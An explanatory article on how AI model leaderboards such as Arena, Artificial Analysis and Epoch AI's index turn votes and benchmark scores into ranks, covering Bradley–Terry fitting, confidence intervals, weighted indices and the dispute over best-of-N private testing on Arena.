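# AI model leaderboards and the case for feedback-oriented evaluation

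## What leaderboards are and what people ask of an evaluation

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by score. Most models on the well-known leaderboards are large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write a reply to a user's request, or "prompt". Some scores come from a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Others come from people who vote on which of two answers they prefer. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, searched code repositories and model-hosting sites and counted 1,045 leaderboards for large general-purpose models alone.

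### Where the score comes from

Fixed tests are the oldest source of leaderboard scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists what such a test needs: a problem to solve, a dataset with one part for training and another for evaluation, a metric, and a public table of results. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The model must identify the digit in each image, and the metric is accuracy, the share of evaluation images it gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so the test can hardly separate good models from better ones any more. Tests for language models look more like school exams. MMLU, for example, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions (Moritz Hardt, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems).

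Voting leaderboards rank models by users' votes rather than against an answer key. The best known is Arena, which opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a user types a prompt and the site shows replies from two unnamed models. The user can send follow-up prompts to the same pair before voting. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and the next prompt goes to a new pair.

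Voters don't have to pick a winner. In the data that *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed, users could choose the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both bad", and 27.5% of 135,634 votes were for one of the last two options. Arena feeds the votes into a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that turns the results of paired comparisons into one strength score per competitor. On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard (Arena, 2026) used 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the second-placed model. Nobody has to check whether the preferred answer is correct, though careful voters may do so.

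An index combines the results of many tests into one number. The idea predates language models, and *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes how it came to be used for computer hardware. In the late 1980s a buyer could choose among Intel, IBM, Sun and many others, and each vendor published whichever speed figures it liked. SPEC, an organisation founded in 1988, assembled a broad set of programs and measured how much faster each machine ran them than a baseline machine did. It then took the geometric mean of the speed-ups. A machine that runs one program twice as fast as the baseline and another eight times as fast scores 4, the square root of 2 × 8. Vendors could also report the results for each program, so a buyer who cared mostly about compilers could check the compiler results. Suites for language models such as GLUE and HELM also combine many tasks, though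 not all in the same way.

The kinds of leaderboard have begun to mix. In June 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company added a table for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The table uses both votes and data on how a session went, including retries and file downloads.

### What people want to know

People come to an evaluation with different questions. A buyer asks which model to use. A research funder may care more about whether the field is advancing, and an engineer building a model needs to know what to fix. A hospital that already has a model in mind wants to know whether it suits a particular job.

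Researchers in speech and language technology distinguished these purposes in the 1990s. In *Overview of Evaluation in Speech and Natural Language Processing*, Hirschman and Thompson use "performance evaluation" for measurement in a specific area that compares rival systems or successive versions of one system. Leaderboards are a form of performance evaluation. "Diagnostic evaluation" profiles a system across the types of input it might meet, usually for its developers. "Adequacy evaluation" determines whether a system will do what a user requires, how well and at what cost. They compare it to consumer magazines' tests of cars and appliances, which often help readers choose without naming an overall best.

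An evaluation result that is useful for one purpose may be of little use for another. Hirschman and Thompson point out that a diagnostic test suite may not reflect how often each kind of input occurs in practice, so its results alone won't show whether a system suits a job. Comparing models won't show this either, since the best of five may be too unreliable for the work, or all five may be good enough.

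Suppose an insurer wants a model to summarise claims letters. In a price comparison on Arena, Claude Fable 5 scores 1506 and costs $40 per million tokens (the words and pieces of words by which vendors bill), while Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scores 1500 and costs $3.50. Six points is a small gap on a list where the cheapest models score below 1300, so the insurer can reasonably try the cheaper model first. The scores are also useful to someone following the field, because new models keep scoring above old ones in the same voting system. But the insurer can't tell from the score whether Muse Spark leaves policy numbers out of its summaries, and Meta's engineers can't tell what to fix. Whichever model ranks higher, both might be too unreliable to use if the letters go out without a human check.

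Arena also publishes narrower tables. In late November, its table for software and IT services had Gemini 4 Carbon ahead by one point (Arena, 2026). That table gives a software company a more relevant comparison, but it still ranks models without listing what they get wrong.

### How leaderboards became central

Around 1960, several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. According to *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), two researchers at Bell Labs then asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards, and compared the rival methods on them. One method, whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, scored 19.6% on the shared characters. Other laboratories asked for copies, and W. H. Highleyman of Bell Labs offered to mail the cards to anyone who paid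 for reproduction and shipping. Bledsoe, one of the method's inventors, then trained it on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first documented split between training and test data. Highleyman called the dataset an incomplete and temporary standard.

Government funding made the practice a norm. AI researchers had delivered little of what they promised in the 1960s, and American funders wanted a way to tell whether projects were making progress. In the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, adopted what is now called the common task framework: a concrete problem, public training data, and scoring on data that the competitors had not seen. Church and Hestness credit the programme manager Charles Wayne, and believe that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America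 at the time. Hirschman and Thompson report that the word error rate in speech recognition halved every two years over six years. In computational linguistics, evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later.

In the 2010s the main contest was ImageNet, a large benchmark for recognising what a photograph shows, and researchers used it to measure the decade's rapid advances in neural networks. GLUE followed in 2018 with a suite of language understanding tasks. Models passed the score of non-expert humans within a year, as *PhysicsBench* (2026) recounts, and researchers replaced GLUE with the harder SuperGLUE. By then developers were starting to train on whatever text they could collect from the web, which also contained the test questions. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* gives this as the reason for building Arena, where real people keep supplying new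 prompts.

By 2026, leaderboards had readers well outside research, and developers could use them when launching models. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer can test unreleased versions under anonymous labels and have a preliminary score published up to two weeks before the model is generally available. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes chief executives reciting their MMLU result to shareholders, and news of an underdog's benchmark scores shaking stock markets. MUFG's *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), from the bank's weekly AI note, prints Arena's top five models for each July since 2023, crediting Arena in the source line. None of the five models listed for July 2025 remained in the top five a year later.

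The evidence on purchases is weaker. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) states that rank correlates with commercial adoption, but it takes this claim from earlier work and does not test it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments issued in January 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, lists procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. It also says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

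*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) offers the closest look at how people actually choose models, based on interviews with eight computer scientists. Its main claim is that all eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough way to narrow the search. The detailed counts are more mixed. Five had little or no prior awareness of LLM leaderboards, only three described using one as a filter, and seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. The participants were recruited through one university's networks and don't represent buyers in general, but the study gives some reason to doubt that everyone simply picks the top model.

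### The terms of the dispute

If a model gets 90% on a test of college-level questions, a modest conclusion is that it would get about 90% on more questions of the same sort. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, this is justified if the test questions are independent of the model (nobody used them in training, for instance), are drawn at random from one population of questions, and are numerous. The test average is then a fair estimate of the population average. The bolder conclusion, that the model has a college graduate's grasp of the subjects, requires further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measurement of a set of models F, A is the added assumptions, and I is the conclusion someone wants to draw. Disputes about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, are mostly about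 the assumptions in A.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It breaks the condition of independence because the model may repeat an answer it could not have worked out. It can happen by accident, and Orr and Kang cite a widely used collection of training text that turned out to include evaluation examples from GLUE.

A score can mislead even when no test questions have leaked. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. If voters like long replies, a developer can train a model to write longer ones and raise its rank on a leaderboard based on votes without making it more useful. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising a score is expensive but much better understood than building a meaningful benchmark for the strongest models.

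An LLM judge is a language model used to grade other models' answers. Judges are useful because essays and programs have no simple answer key, and human graders are slow. Arena began using one in October 2026 to decide when an agent's command had failed because of the agent's mistake, since its earlier rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that judges favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for bias with a sample of human grades, but once the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

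Critics argue that a rank is the wrong thing for an evaluation to produce. They say developers can inflate it, and even without inflation it reflects priorities somebody else chose and gives an engineer nothing to act on. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts in their Arena data concerned programming and software, which suits some users far better than others. They built an interface that lets users decide how much each type of prompt should count. Other critics want feedback-oriented evaluation, which shows developers and users where a model succeeds and fails. It usually produces a capability profile, a breakdown by skill, subject or type of request.

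Defenders of leaderboards argue that competition over ranks has worked despite its faults. Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts the standard criticisms but still credits benchmarks with driving the field's progress. The defence rests on the order of the models rather than their scores, because accuracy changes from one dataset to the next. Researchers built ImageNot to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. Hardt does not extend this argument to the benchmark suites that now rank language models, where adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

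## How votes and test scores become a rank

Arena ranks models by turning millions of votes into one score per model. Leaderboards built on tests combine results from tests of unequal difficulty, and many models have never taken the same ones. In both cases, the people who run the leaderboard make choices that can change which model comes first.

### From votes to an Arena score

The Bradley–Terry model, which Arena fits to its votes, gives each competitor a positive number, its strength s. When two competitors meet, each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength:

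P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A model with strength 3 should win 60% of its votes against a model with strength 2. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, use the natural logarithm of the strength instead, written ξ. The formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

and the probability depends only on the difference between the two values. A computer then searches for the set of ξ values that makes the recorded votes most probable.

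Suppose A, B and C have met in 100 votes per pair, and A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C 60 times each. That gives A 120 wins, B 100 and C 80. The best-fitting values put A 0.27 above B and B 0.27 above C. With those values, the model predicts that A beats B 56.7% of the time and C 63.3% of the time. These rates add up to A's 120 wins, but neither matches the 60% in the votes. The model multiplies odds, so if A beats B at 3 to 2 and B beats C at 3 to 2, A should beat C at 9 to 4, or 69% of the time. A won only 60% of those votes, so no set of values can match all three results exactly.

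Differences like 0.27 are awkward to read, so the usual scale multiplies them by 400/ln 10, about 174, which makes this one 47 points. It also adds a constant to every score. With R for the rescaled score,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Because the constant cancels out, a score of 1,527 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. The table below converts some gaps between scores into win rates. Its last column gives the number of decisive head-to-head votes needed before a 95% interval around that win rate excludes 50%.

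| Lead in points | Expected share of wins | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51.0% | about 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 1,160 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 180 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 45 |

The last column comes from the standard interval for a proportion, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 20-point lead, p is 0.5288, so the margin of error must be smaller than 0.0288 to exclude an even split, which requires about 1,160 votes. Ties raise the total needed, to about 1,600 if undecided votes are as common as Jung and colleagues found on Arena. Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead in November corresponds to winning 51 votes in 100 against the runner-up.

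Arena also uses indirect comparisons between models. If A and B have both faced C many times, those votes help place A relative to B.

### What the fit assumes

The fit is reliable only if each pair of models gets a similar mix of prompts and voters. If one pair received mostly programming prompts, its result would not be comparable with the others. The fit also depends on how often each pair is compared, and Arena does not pair models evenly. Under LMArena's May 2025 policy, a new model had a sampling weight of 5 until it had collected 3,000 votes, and the top ten models had a weight of 3. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that the site changes these weights as it adds and removes models.

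Uneven pairing distorts the scores because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe voters perfectly, as the example showed. If the site had almost never paired A with C, votes on that pair would have had little effect on the fit, and the two gaps would have come out at about 70 points each instead of 47. To correct for this, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the chance that its pair came up, so a vote on a pair drawn 1% of the time counts five times as much as one on a pair drawn 5% of the time. The resulting scores approximate what voters would have produced if every pair had met equally often. Reweighting votes doesn't help if a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result.

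The model also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A must be stronger than C. Voters can violate this. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by 60 to 40, all three would get the same score, even though voters had a clear preference in every pairing.

Finally, the comparisons must connect all the models. If two groups of models were compared only within each group, the votes could not determine how far apart the groups' scores should be. Similarly, a model that won all its votes would have no finite score, since a higher score would always fit the votes better.

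LMArena has published its current ranking code as a package called Arena-Rank. It includes a reweighting step for models with fewer votes and an extension of the Bradley–Terry model. The company uses the extension for its "style-controlled" tables, which are meant to separate the effect of an answer's style from the model's strength.

### When a lead is a tie

Every Arena score comes with a confidence interval, because another batch of votes would have given a slightly different score. Chiang and colleagues compared two ways of computing the interval and chose "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. In that case, however, the interval covers the best-fitting Bradley–Terry score, which can still mispredict a particular pairing.

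3,000 decisive votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength give an interval of about ±12 points. Under the 2025 policy, 3,000 votes was normally enough for a model to enter the public table.

Arena now gives each model a raw rank and a rank spread. The raw rank is the model's place when the scores are sorted, with no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst places consistent with the intervals. A model's best rank is one plus the number of other models whose lower limit is above its upper limit. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit.

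| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1494–1506 | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 1493 | 1488–1498 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1485 | 1481–1489 | 3 | 2–3 |

B is seven points behind A but could be first, because their intervals overlap between 1494 and 1498. A press release calling A the top model would be right about the raw rank, but the votes don't show whether A or B is better.

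Arena's announcement defines two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that wording A and C are also tied, because both could be second, even though A's entire score interval lies above C's. Comparing the score intervals is a better test but still a rough one, because two 95% intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. If the errors are independent, the gap between A and B has an interval of about ±8 points. Their seven-point gap is therefore too small to separate them, but a nine-point gap would have been enough, even though their intervals would still overlap.

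The 2024 method instead gave each model its best possible rank, so several models could share first place. A claim to be "number one on Arena" may therefore have meant joint first in one year and highest raw score in another.

### Averaging tests with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, builds a merged index by the simpler method of running the same tests on each model and averaging the results with weights it has chosen. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index has nine tests in four equally weighted categories, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

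| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt (hard subset) 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Most of these tests produce a percentage. AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects, instead produces a Bradley–Terry-type score from comparisons, some of which are judged by language models. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from this score, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A Briefcase score of 1000 becomes 0.25 and adds 3.75 points to the index, and another 100 Briefcase points add 0.75. Because such scores change as new models are added, the company freezes each model's Briefcase score when the model joins the index.

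Raschka, who maintains a gallery of model architectures, publishes category scores that show how a model's total is averaged. Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. The average is 26, which matches the model's official total. A model that scored 26 in all four categories would get the same total.

How much a test affects the order depends on its weight and on how far apart the models score on it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on the index in September 2026, six points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the newer model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience had fallen from 92% to 51%. That test had a weight of 5%, so the drop added two points to the index score. A 19-point improvement on Terminal-Bench, which had twice the weight, added slightly less. Together, the two changes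 account for about four of the six points.

Changing the list of tests changes a model's score even if the model stays the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 in June 2026, under version 4.1, and 50 in September, under version 4.3. Between those versions, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models were scoring close to the maximum, and added harder tasks, so the drop almost certainly reflects the change in tests.

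Changing the tests in an index can also change the order of the models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of its index on September 4, Claude Fable 5.1 led and GPT-6 Astra was second, four points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.3 introduced a harder edition of Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA. GPT-6 Astra came first on both new tests. By September 9 it was level with Fable 5.1 at 53, and its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol had grown to six points. The two tests made up 15% of the index, according to Artificial Analysis's table of weights.

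Version 5 dropped three more tests that had carried a quarter of the weight in version 4.3, so Raschka keeps scores from the two versions in separate fields. He lists a model as missing if it has no version 5 score, even if it had an older one.

### Fitting tests to one scale

An average only works if every model has taken every test. The research group Epoch AI uses results from many sources, and most pairings of model and test have no score. When Ho, Denain and colleagues first fitted the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), they had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of a full table.

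Their solution resembles the Bradley–Terry model, with a benchmark in the place of the opponent. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so nobody has to decide in advance which benchmarks are hard. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if, as with votes, other models' results connect them.

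A benchmark's slope describes how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own level more sharply than WeirdML does, but it works over a narrower range and is nearly useless for models far above or below that level.

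The current index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch adjusts the raw scores. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a score of 25% becomes zero because guessing would yield as much. Epoch also corrects for errors in a benchmark, which lower the highest score a model can get. The first version of FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its lower tiers, so a raw score of 40% there counts as about 70%. Epoch then takes each model's best score on each benchmark across different settings.

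Epoch's units are arbitrary. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores everything else relative to them, with a 90% interval. These intervals are often as wide as the gaps between successive record-holders. Epoch gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7 (interval 140.9 to 143.7) and Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6 (interval 142.6 to 147.3). The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead equals less than two months of progress.

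A new benchmark affects this index less directly than it affects a weighted average, because the fit allows for the benchmark's difficulty, so a hard one doesn't lower every score. But each new result can change the estimated difficulties and slopes, and through them the estimated capabilities. Epoch AI therefore warns in its *FAQ* that a model's ECI may shift slightly even when its own data have not changed. The difficulty estimates are also least certain for new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues thought their method probably overestimated how hard these were, since few models had yet scored well on them.

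The ECI's larger weakness is that it reduces a model's capabilities to a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no one number can capture them, but assume for simplicity that it can. When they looked for places where this assumption fails, they found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They call this weak evidence that the companies had specialised in different things. A specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is excellent in its own field.

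### Why some questions tell more than others

The same kind of curve can describe single questions. Psychologists developed this approach, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams. In 2021, Rodriguez and colleagues proposed using it for language-model leaderboards, estimating each question's difficulty and each model's skill together.

A plain average gives every question equal weight, but a question that every model answers correctly, or that none does, has no effect on their order. In the standard statistical model, which gives each question a difficulty and a slope α, the information a question provides about a model's skill is α²p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is largest when p is one half and falls to about a fifth of that when p is 0.95. For a given p, doubling the slope quadruples the information. A test of 1,000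 questions may therefore have only a few hundred that help to separate the current leaders.

A fitted ranking can still look much like a ranking by raw score. If all models answer the same questions and all the slopes are equal, ordering them by estimated skill is the same as ordering them by number of correct answers. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for research and development in computer science, puts its agents and tasks on one fitted scale, and the order is almost the same as by pass rate. Item models matter more when AI models have taken different tests, or when someone wants a shorter test that gives nearly the same results.

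Item response theory may not be the best tool for making the shorter test. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) tried to predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from 5% of its questions. They chose questions that were closely related to the total score but overlapped little with each other, then used a form of regression. This predicted scores more accurately than existing methods, including one based on item response theory, except when they had results from very few earlier models. A question can have an ideal difficulty and still add little if another question already tests the same thing.

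### The same models in different orders

Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena in late November but ranked no higher than fourth on the Artificial Analysis index. On November 18, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it slightly below Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon, which was third behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Timing may explain some of the difference, since new models need time to collect votes. The rest is unsurprising, because Arena's voters judge replies to their own prompts, while half of the Artificial Analysis index is office work and coding.

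Two indices built from tests can also disagree. Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on Artificial Analysis' index on September 22, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Articles* page. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra held the record of 169 until Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11. If Epoch had scored Opus 5.5 by then, its score was no higher than Astra's.

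Neither order is a mistake. Epoch includes chess puzzles and advanced mathematics, derives each benchmark's weight from the fit, and keeps a model's best result across settings. Artificial Analysis fixes its weights by hand and lists a model's reasoning settings separately. A buyer who cares mainly about coding might reasonably choose different weights. Whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra has a lead over the other depends on the index. Artificial Analysis had Fable ahead, while Epoch reported on November 17 that the two were roughly tied, although its staff graded Fable 17 points higher on tasks from their own work.

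## How to check the way a rank was obtained

The interval beside an Arena score accounts for luck in the votes, but not for the advantage a developer gets by entering ten versions of a model and publishing only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that large companies were privately testing many versions on Arena. They also accused the site of giving those companies' models more votes and of retiring models without notice. Arena rejected most of this. Both sides published enough numbers to check their claims, and neither side is entirely right.

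### What the audit found

Singh and colleagues assembled records of about 2 million battles, Arena's name for comparisons between two unnamed models. Their audit covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, so the researchers looked for them on the site. From January to March 2025, they used a script to collect 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, by asking the models who they were and voting for a tie. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have changed any scores.

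On the main leaderboard, 27 of the unreleased models identified themselves as Meta's. Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

A model's description of itself is weak evidence of who made it. Some of Arena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Seven of the 27 models counted as Meta's, all with names beginning "unicorn-engine", gave four or fewer identifying replies, and two of them gave only one. But the other 20 gave at least eight each, and Arena disputed many other points in its reply but not the count.

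The authors had a stake in the outcome because eight of the thirteen worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere competes on Arena. They disclose this, and explain that the project began when they submitted a model in late 2024 and thought it was getting too few battles. A post on Cohere's website, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), promotes the same recommendations, some of which would bring more votes to models like Cohere's. This is a reason to check the interpretation of the counts, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

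Arena answered that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for. By its count, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had tested none before it began experimenting for the study. Both accounts can be true, since all providers may have been allowed to test several versions without many of them knowing it. Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may do so, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. The evidence shows that providers used private testing very unequally, but not that Arena turned anyone away.

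### Picking the best of several scores

Best-of-N selection means testing N versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose the versions are identical, so their scores differ only through luck in the votes, and each score's error has standard deviation σ. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, so the higher score is too high by half the mean gap. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the mean gap is 2σ/√π, which makes the higher score too high by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ.

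If a single score has probability F(x) of falling below some level x, the probability that all N scores do is F(x)^N. This probability shrinks as N grows, so the best score tends to be higher, though each extra version adds less than the one before. On average, the best of three identical versions exceeds their true score by 0.85σ, the best of ten by 1.54σ and the best of 27 by 2.00σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. If σ is 10 points, the best of ten should score about 15 points too high.

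Real candidates for release are rarely identical. Singh and colleagues write a version's observed score as

observed score = μ + δ + ε

where μ is the average of the whole family of versions, δ is how far this version truly differs from that average, and ε is luck. If the true differences have a standard deviation of σ_true and the luck has one of σ_noise, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(σ_true² + σ_noise²). The winner's expected lead over the family average is this figure multiplied by the same factor as before (1.54 for ten versions). On average, a share σ_true²/(σ_true² + σ_noise²) of the lead is real. The table uses 10 points of noise and, in the last three columns, true differences with a standard deviation of 20.

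| Versions tested | Identical versions: lead from luck | Different versions: total lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 34 | 28 | 7 |
| 27 | 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| 50 | 22 | 50 | 40 | 10 |

Fresh votes remove the part of a lead that is due to luck, because new voters have no reason to repeat the old voters' errors. The real part remains however many votes come in. Singh and colleagues call the whole lead selection bias. Arena replied that its site helps developers find their best models and "that is a good thing".

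Arena has a point, because a company that tests 27 versions and releases the one voters like best does have a model that voters like better. But a rival that entered only one version had no such choice, so the final order partly reflects how many versions each company tried. The improvement is also measured only by the preferences of Arena's voters, who may like that version for reasons that matter little elsewhere.

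Developers can benefit from luck even without private testing. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied developers who openly enter several copies of the same model. They assumed that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes, and proved that copying helps when a model has a fair chance of first place but isn't certain to get it. Each copy receives its own votes, which gives the developer another chance at a lucky score. A copy also gives every other model a new opponent, which can help or hurt the developer, but this effect is small when each pair has many votes.

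A few points can change a model's rank when scores are close together. When Hays and colleagues were writing, Arena's first-placed model beat the twentieth 58% of the time, a gap of 56 points, or about three points per place. At that spacing, 15 points of luck would move a model about five places.

### How much the selection was worth

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two estimates of the gain from testing several versions of a model. In the May 2025 text, a box of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text and an appendix report about 50 points from testing 20. These estimates can't come from the same assumptions, because a 50-point gain from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, and with that spread the best of ten would gain about 41. Neither estimate appears in the paper's NeurIPS conference abstract or in the slides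 that Singh and colleagues prepared for the conference.

Arena correctly objected that the simulation behind these figures used an arbitrary variance. Both the average of 1200 and the variance around it were assumptions, and the size of the gain depends on the variance. The simulation illustrates how selection works, but it can't show how many points Meta gained.

Arena estimates that luck alone adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. For the same case, the appendix by Singh and colleagues gives 17.7 points, but its formula, σ√(2 ln N), is an upper bound. Replacing √(2 ln N) with the more exact factor for 50 versions, 2.25, gives an expected gain of 14 points, since 3,000 votes produce noise (σ) of about 6.3 points. The two estimates for identical versions are therefore only a few points apart. Arena and Singh and colleagues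 disagree about how much the versions really differed, and the scores that would settle this are private.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates, by resampling real votes from 4,676 Arena matches, that the expected gain from picking the best of 27 versions is 32, 45 or 56 points, depending on how the evaluation was configured. These numbers are probably too high for a typical launch. The median model had 3,464 votes when it entered the public table, and with that many votes, luck adds about 12 points to the score of the best of 27 identical versions.

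Singh and colleagues also ran a live test in March 2025. They submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that handles images, without telling Arena that they were identical. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks.

| Test | Higher score | Lower score | Other models in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of the 8B model | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 4 |
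| Different versions of the 32B model | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 9 |

Arena pointed out that the intervals of the identical copies overlap, although it quotes slightly different figures (1069 ±27 and 1054 ±18/22). It correctly concluded that the gap was ordinary noise. With intervals this wide, two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But best-of-N selection exploits ordinary noise. A company that had both results could publish only the higher score, 1069, and gain four places without improving its model.

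The 38-point gap between the different versions is harder to attribute to chance. Their intervals also overlap, but the gap itself has a margin of error of roughly ±34 points, so its interval narrowly excludes zero and voters probably did prefer one version. This fits the claim that choosing among different candidates raises a score more than choosing among copies, though it is only one pair and the true difference could be very small.

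### Who gets the votes

The audit has less data to support its claim about sampling. Singh and colleagues report that models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, ten times the highest rate for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. OpenAI's figure comes from a single day, February 28, 2025, when GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles the script collected. The model's label is dated the previous day, which suggests it was new, and Arena deliberately shows new models more often. Google's figure comes from 52 of 152 battles on another day.

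These are the highest rates among many models and many days, so best-of-N selection inflates them too, but luck can't explain a difference as large as 34% against 3%. Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

Extra battles narrow the confidence interval around a model's score without directly raising the score. They also give the developer users' prompts, which help in training the model to answer similar ones. In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data greatly improved results on Arena-style prompts.

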